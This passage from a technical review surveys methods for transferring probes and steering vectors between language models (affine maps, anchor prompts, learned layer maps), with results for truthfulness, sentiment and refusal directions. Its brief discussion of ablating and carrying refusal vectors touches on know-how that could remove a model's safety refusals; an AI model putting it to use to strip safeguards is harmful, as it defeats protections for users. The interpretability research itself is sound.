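| Further fine-tuning | Check | Check; estimate again if the old vector no longer works |
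| Quantisation or merging | Check | Check |
| Separate training | Estimate again or fit a map | Estimate again or fit a map |

The advice on quantisation and merging is theoretical. Quantisation stores parameters at lower precision. Glass and colleagues did not include it in their experiments, but they warn that it may damage an edit at least as much as fine-tuning. Plain rounding keeps the coordinates, so a vector should remain roughly valid. Methods such as QuaRot rotate the residual stream first, so the vector would need the same rotation. Merging averages the parameters of several checkpoints. If they come from the same base, their coordinates should match, but the merged model's refusal direction could lie somewhere between theirs. For both changes, a useful test would compare the old vector, a new estimate and a random vector in the altered checkpoint.

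Tests of a refusal vector should include both ablation and addition. For a chat model that refuses reliably, estimating a new vector takes only minutes, so copying an old one saves little time. Copying is more useful when the new checkpoint rarely refuses, as with many base models, because a vector estimated from that checkpoint may be too weak to use.

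## Directions carried between models by a fitted map

A direction copied unchanged from one separately trained model to another will probably fail, but researchers can convert it first. They run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a map that predicts model B's activations from model A's. Then they apply the map to a direction from A and test whether the result works as well in B as a direction estimated there. Because fitting the map requires no labels for truth or refusal, A's direction can work in B only if the two models represent the concept similarly in relation to ordinary text.

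### Fitting the map

The usual choice is an affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text, at one chosen layer in each. The models can have different widths, because M has one row for each coordinate of B and one column for each coordinate of A. Sadeghi and Becker find M and b by ridge regression, which minimises

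Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α |M|²

The sum runs over the texts, and |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Each row of M has thousands of weights, so without the penalty the map would fit much of the noise in the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker choose α by testing the map on other texts.

They fit a separate map for the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. N is not the inverse of M. A matrix between spaces of different widths has no inverse, and even when the widths match, noise makes N differ from M's inverse. Suppose each model had a single coordinate, and h_B were h_A plus independent noise with the same variance as h_A. The best slope would be 1 for predicting h_B from h_A but 1/2 for predicting h_A from h_B, because half of the variance in h_B would be noise.

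### Different rules for steering vectors and probes

A steering vector v is a displacement. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, its translation moves by

(M(h_A + v) + b) − (M h_A + b) = M v

The constant b cancels, so the steering vector for B is Mv.

A probe is a set of weights w that turns an activation into a score. To use it in B, a researcher can translate B's activation back into A's space and apply w there:

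wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc

The probe's weights in B are therefore Nᵀw. The constant wᵀc shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the AUROC, but a threshold for calling a statement true would have to shift by the same amount. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) had already used both rules.

If the map is a pure rotation R, then N = Rᵀ and Nᵀ = R, so the two rules agree. If the map also stretches space, moving a probe by M can ruin it. Suppose an activation (x, y) in A becomes (x, 10y) in B, and a probe in A has the weights (1, 0.2). The probe rule gives the weights (1, 0.02) in B, so the score is x + 0.02 × 10y = x + 0.2y, the same as in A. Moving the probe by M gives (1, 2), so the score becomes x + 20y, and the probe is almost useless if y is unrelated to the concept.

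### Transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker connected Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all in their chat versions, in all six ordered pairs. They fitted the maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, using each one in full and again as only its first half. The concepts were truthfulness, from TruthfulQA answers, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews, which makes twelve cases. For each case they calculated how much of the target model's own performance the carried direction kept:

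probe share = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

steering share = effect of carried vector / effect of own vector

The probe carried between models was adjusted for the spread within each class, and the carried steering vector was the difference-in-means. The steering effect was measured for truthfulness as the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words. The two steering vectors were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

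| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance, and the carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the target vector's effect. The probes kept a larger share than the steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, all except sentiment carried from Llama to Qwen.

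Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 80% strong and a share below 50% weak. By these rules, both the probe and steering transfer in two cases (sentiment from Llama and from Gemma into Qwen), and only the probe transfers in one (truthfulness from Llama into Gemma). The other nine cases are inconclusive because the steering share falls between the two limits. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probes and steering as a tendency.

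Swapping the rules confirmed that probes and steering vectors need different ones. Probes moved by M kept 62 to 87% of the target's performance in the eight cases where the target was Llama or Qwen, but between −10% and 17% in the four where it was Gemma. A negative share means the probe did worse than chance. Steering vectors moved by the probe rule had less effect than those moved by M in all twelve cases.

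Sadeghi and Becker also fitted a map that could only rotate or reflect activations, apart from handling the difference in width. In ten cases it transferred probes about as well as the ridge maps did. In the two transfers of sentiment probes to Gemma, the probes kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% under the ridge maps. A rotation therefore accounts for much of the mismatch between these models' probes, as expected from the rotation argument. They did not steer with vectors from this map.

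### Cosines between carried and native vectors

Sadeghi and Becker compared the cosine between a carried difference-in-means and the target's own with a chance level. To estimate that level, they shuffled the labels in the source model, recomputed the difference-in-means, carried it over and measured its cosine with the target's vector. The 95th percentile of these chance cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 across cases, whereas random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.02. Differences between arbitrary groups of texts evidently lie along the few directions in which activations vary most, and a fitted map matches those directions too. A cosine of 0.5 between a carried vector and the target's own is therefore not always good evidence of a shared concept.

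In ten cases, the true labels gave cosines of 0.53 to 0.81, above the chance level for each case. In the two sentiment cases into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, yet the carried vectors kept 72% and 70% of the steering effect. Gemma's own difference-in-means vector had an AUROC of only 0.63 for sentiment, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. A carried vector without those components can have a low cosine with Gemma's own vector and still steer sentiment.

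The cosines and steering shares do not measure how well a carried vector would work for ablation. By the 1 − c² rule, removing a carried vector whose cosine with the native vector is 0.53 would leave 72% of the component along the native vector, and removing one with a cosine of 0.81 would leave 34%.

### Reasons to doubt the gap between probes and steering

The probe shares look better than they should, because AUROC has a ceiling at 1. An alternative measure is d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of the spread within each class. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width,

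d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. If the carried probe loses a third of that, its d′ is 1.77 and its AUROC 0.895, which still counts as 84% of the performance above chance. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65 to 79%, and they beat steering in nine cases instead of eleven. All six truthfulness cases still favour probes, but only three of the six sentiment cases do.

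The twelve cases are also not independent, because they involve only three models. Each model appears in four of the six pairs, so a peculiarity of Gemma affects most of the table.

A poor map could also produce the gap. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new Wikipedia sentences, but only 23 to 47% on the reviews and 13 to 26% on the truthfulness texts. In every pair, the map fitted the reviews better than the truthfulness texts, and steering also transferred better for sentiment, as one would expect if errors in the map caused much of the loss. But the maps into Gemma fitted the truthfulness texts better than the other maps did, and truthfulness steering transferred worst into Gemma. Explained variance depends mostly on the directions in which the target's activations vary most, so it may be a bad guide to how well a map carries the truth direction.

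Such errors may harm steering more than probing. A probe needs only one number from the map, the score along w. A carried steering vector has thousands of coordinates, and errors in any of them can disturb the model without adding to the intended effect. If the total disturbance is held fixed, the useful part of the vector must then be smaller. Sadeghi and Becker accept that some of the loss may come from the maps, so their finding that models "agree more on how a concept is read than on how it is changed" holds only for maps fitted in this way. Refitting the maps on unlabelled questions and reviews would show whether the gap closes.

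The gap is clearer for another concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker gave each model 4,000 trivia questions and labelled a question "unknown" if none of six answers was correct. In most of these cases the model had said it didn't know, so the direction is close to one for declining to answer. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of the target's performance, or 82 to 92% by d′. On uncertain errors, carried steering vectors increased "I don't know" answers by only 30 to 79% as much as the target's own vector did. Probes did better in all six pairs on either measure, although the same doubts about the maps apply.

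Even a perfect map could not show that the models share a concept of truth, because Sadeghi and Becker estimated and tested the truthfulness directions only on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues had found that a probe trained on that dataset transferred poorly to other datasets within one model, so the probe carried between models may be detecting a feature of TruthfulQA answers that all three models represent.

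### What the fitting text contains

A map can learn to match features between two models only if those features vary in the text used to fit it. Wikipedia contains few false sentences and few strong opinions, so it provides little information about how truth or sentiment in one model corresponds to truth or sentiment in the other. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that such gaps in the fitting text matter.

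They connected smaller and larger models of the same family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they trained the forward and backward maps together on web pages, penalizing activations that did not return to their starting point after a round trip. To test the maps, they started processing a text in one model, translated the activations partway through, and let the other model finish. Going from the small Gemma to the large one raised the loss 39% above the large model's own, while the reverse raised it 8% above the small model's own. A linear map from the small model's 2,304 dimensions can reach at most 2,304 of the large model's 3,584, and it can't supply information that the small model never computed.

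On eight text-classification datasets, a probe trained in the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate in the larger one as a probe trained there. Steering transferred less evenly. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make the Gemma models answer in another language and carried them from the small model to the large one. The table shows the share of answers in the intended language for some of the 20 languages:

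| Language | Large model's own vector | Vector carried from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in the web pages. It probably failed for Greek because the map was fitted on too little Greek text. Models also know common languages best, but poor knowledge of Greek can't explain the failure, since the large model's own Greek vector worked well. For French and Italian, the carried vector outperformed the native one, presumably because the native vector was poorly estimated. A share above 100% would then reflect the target's poor vector as much as good transfer.

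Vectors for following instructions, such as using a required answer format, transferred worse in the chat versions of these models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the chat template's tokens, which do not occur in ordinary web pages. This is especially concerning for refusal, since researchers usually take refusal directions from those tokens.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted maps between the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2. They used ten million tokens of general text for the base models and a mixture that was one-third chat conversations for the chat models. They report that a refusal vector carried in either direction had the same effect as the target model's own.

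The evidence for that equivalence is thin. Each point on the curves averages 15 answers, so a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and a difference of 30 points between two vectors could be chance. A language model rated whether the answers were harmless, not whether they were refusals. The test also relied on labels in the target model, because Bello and colleagues had first used labelled requests to find layers where steering worked in both models. The test supports some correspondence between two sizes of one model family but can't measure how close it is.

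Bello and colleagues compute the carried vectors as Mv + b, but v is a displacement, so b should cancel. Unless b is short compared with Mv, adding it makes the vectors for different behaviours more similar in direction.

Bello and colleagues steered the large model with its own vector and with a carried one, then compared its answers on 13 multiple-choice tasks about traits such as narcissism and openness. The average correlations were between 0.73 and 0.98. But the same model answered the same questions in both conditions, so its answers would correlate strongly even if neither vector had any effect. Steering with random vectors would provide the missing baseline.

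In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) matched the text to the concept even more closely. According to Bello and colleagues, they fitted their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. They mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs an output, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Fitting on the concept's own data should make transfer easier, but it also makes success less informative, because a flexible function trained on harmful and harmless requests can learn how the target model separates them even if the models have no wider similarity.

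### Reference prompts in place of a fitted map

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid training a map for each pair. They run every model on the same 300 prompts from a collection of benchmarks and describe a direction by its cosine with each of the 300 activations, after subtracting their mean. If Â_A is the matrix whose rows are model A's centred activations, scaled to length one, the description of a direction r_A is

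c = Â_A r_A

which is a list of 300 numbers whatever the width of the model. Rotating the model leaves c the same, so descriptions from different models can be compared. To obtain a direction for a new model B, Kim and Han average c over several source models and compute

r_B ∝ Â_Bᵀ c

With one source model, these formulas combine into r_B ∝ (Â_Bᵀ Â_A) r_A. The bracketed matrix is a linear map from A to B calculated from 300 unlabelled texts, so the method estimates a map without training one. Unlike ridge regression, the method does not correct for how much A varies in each direction. If A and B were the same model, the map would be ÂᵀÂ, which is generally not the identity matrix and would lengthen the part of r_A along the directions in which A varies most.

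Kim and Han studied ten contrasts in chat models from five families. Directions for the same contrast had an average cosine of 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. The missing correction for variation might explain Gemma's low figure, since Sadeghi and Becker found that differences-in-means in a newer Gemma were mostly unrelated to the concepts. The 0.79 is somewhat inflated because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this similarity. In their plots, however, the directions group by contrast and not by model, which would not happen if all the directions just resembled each other in general.

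They then left out one model at a time and trained classifiers on the other models' 300-number descriptions of prompts. In separating harmful from harmless requests, the classifiers' average AUROC on the left-out model was 0.95 for the four similar families and 0.80 for Gemma. Carrying the shared refusal direction into an unseen model raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points on requests from other datasets. Because the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, the experiment doesn't show which of the two the models share.

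The "factual" contrast reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the four families, but it isn't a truth direction. Its positive examples are exam questions and its negative examples are opinion survey questions. The two sets differ in topic and wording, and neither contains false statements.

### Which layers correspond

Mapping between single layers requires choosing which layers to connect. The simplest method is to match them by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker used layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, all at 44% of the depth. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated most strongly with it. This paired layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model with layer 33 of the larger one. Bello and colleagues connected layer 20 with layer 20 in the same two base models, which is relatively much earlier in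 the larger model. Both studies report successful transfers on different tasks, so the pairing may not need to be exact.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the pairing together with the translation. For each input, their method calculates a table of weights α, in which α_lj is the contribution of source layer j to target layer l:

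x_l = Σ α_lj h_j, summed over all source layers j

The weights in each row add up to 1. A projection shared by all layers then translates x_l into the target's space, and a small neural network corrects the result. Sudakov and colleagues trained this map on about 1,000 instruction prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have up to 8 billion parameters.

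The learned tables match layers roughly in order of depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. On a nearest-neighbour test of the translated activations, the method scored 0.81 to 0.85, depending on the relative sizes of the models. It scored 0.69 to 0.76 when layers were instead matched one-to-one by relative depth. Restricting the learned table to a single source layer for each target layer also lowered every retrieval score.

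These results favour using several layers, but they don't prove that one model spreads across several neighbouring layers what the other does in a single layer. Neighbouring layers share most of their content because each adds to the same residual stream. Combining them can reduce noise and supply more information than using any one alone, and the exact weight given to each may mean little.

The method's weights change with the input and its last step is nonlinear, so no single vector in one model corresponds to a given vector in the other. Sudakov and colleagues translate a model's activations into the space of a second model and apply the second model's probe or steering vector there. They report that a probe for hallucinations and a steering intervention both transferred better this way than with the other maps they tried.

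| Study | Models connected | Function | Text for the fit | Choice of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Three families | Affine map for each ordered pair | Wikipedia sentences | Equal relative depth |
| Chen and colleagues | Two sizes in each of three families | Two affine maps trained together | Web pages | Highest correlation of activations |
| Bello and colleagues | Two sizes of Gemma 2 | Affine map | General text, with conversations for chat models | For refusal, layers where steering worked in both |
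| Oozeer and colleagues | Different sizes and families | Mainly a nonlinear autoencoder | The data behind the steering vectors | One pair of layers |
| Kim and Han | Five families | Cosines with reference prompts | 300 benchmark prompts | Highest similarity of directions |
| Sudakov and colleagues | 42 ordered pairs from three families | Layer weights, projection and small network | About 1,000 instruction prompts | Learned with the map |

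### Where the estimation goes

Transfer through a map fitted on neutral text is better evidence of shared structure than finding a direction separately in each model. Separate estimates use labels in both models, and almost any model that processes the distinction will have some direction that fits the labels. The map is fitted without labels, so it can't be adjusted to suit the concept. If a probe trained on one model then works in the other, both models must encode whatever the probe detects, and a single linear function must be able to match the two encodings. The platonic representation hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement, but the agreement is far from complete, since the maps leave 30 to 52% of the variance unexplained even on neutral text.

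The vector still depends on an estimate made for each pair of models. A map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million coefficients, and fitting them requires activations from both models at the chosen layers. Connecting every ordered pair of seven models takes 42 maps, whereas Kim and Han's method needs only one set of 300 activations from each model. Both methods require access to the new model's activations, as does estimating the direction from scratch in that model.

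A fitted map reduces the labelled data a researcher needs in the target model, and one map can carry directions for any number of concepts. For a single concept, the saving is small. Estimating a new direction takes only a few hundred labelled examples, while Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 texts through both models to fit a map. The researcher also needs some labelled examples in the target to test whether a carried steering vector keeps 44% of the effect or 93%, and those examples could often be used to estimate the direction there directly.

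A map is more useful when the direction estimated from the target model itself is poor, as it was for French in the large Gemma. The same may hold for refusal in a model that seldom refuses. To test this, researchers could map a refusal vector from a model that refuses reliably into the target, then compare it with the target's own vector and with random vectors passed through the same map.
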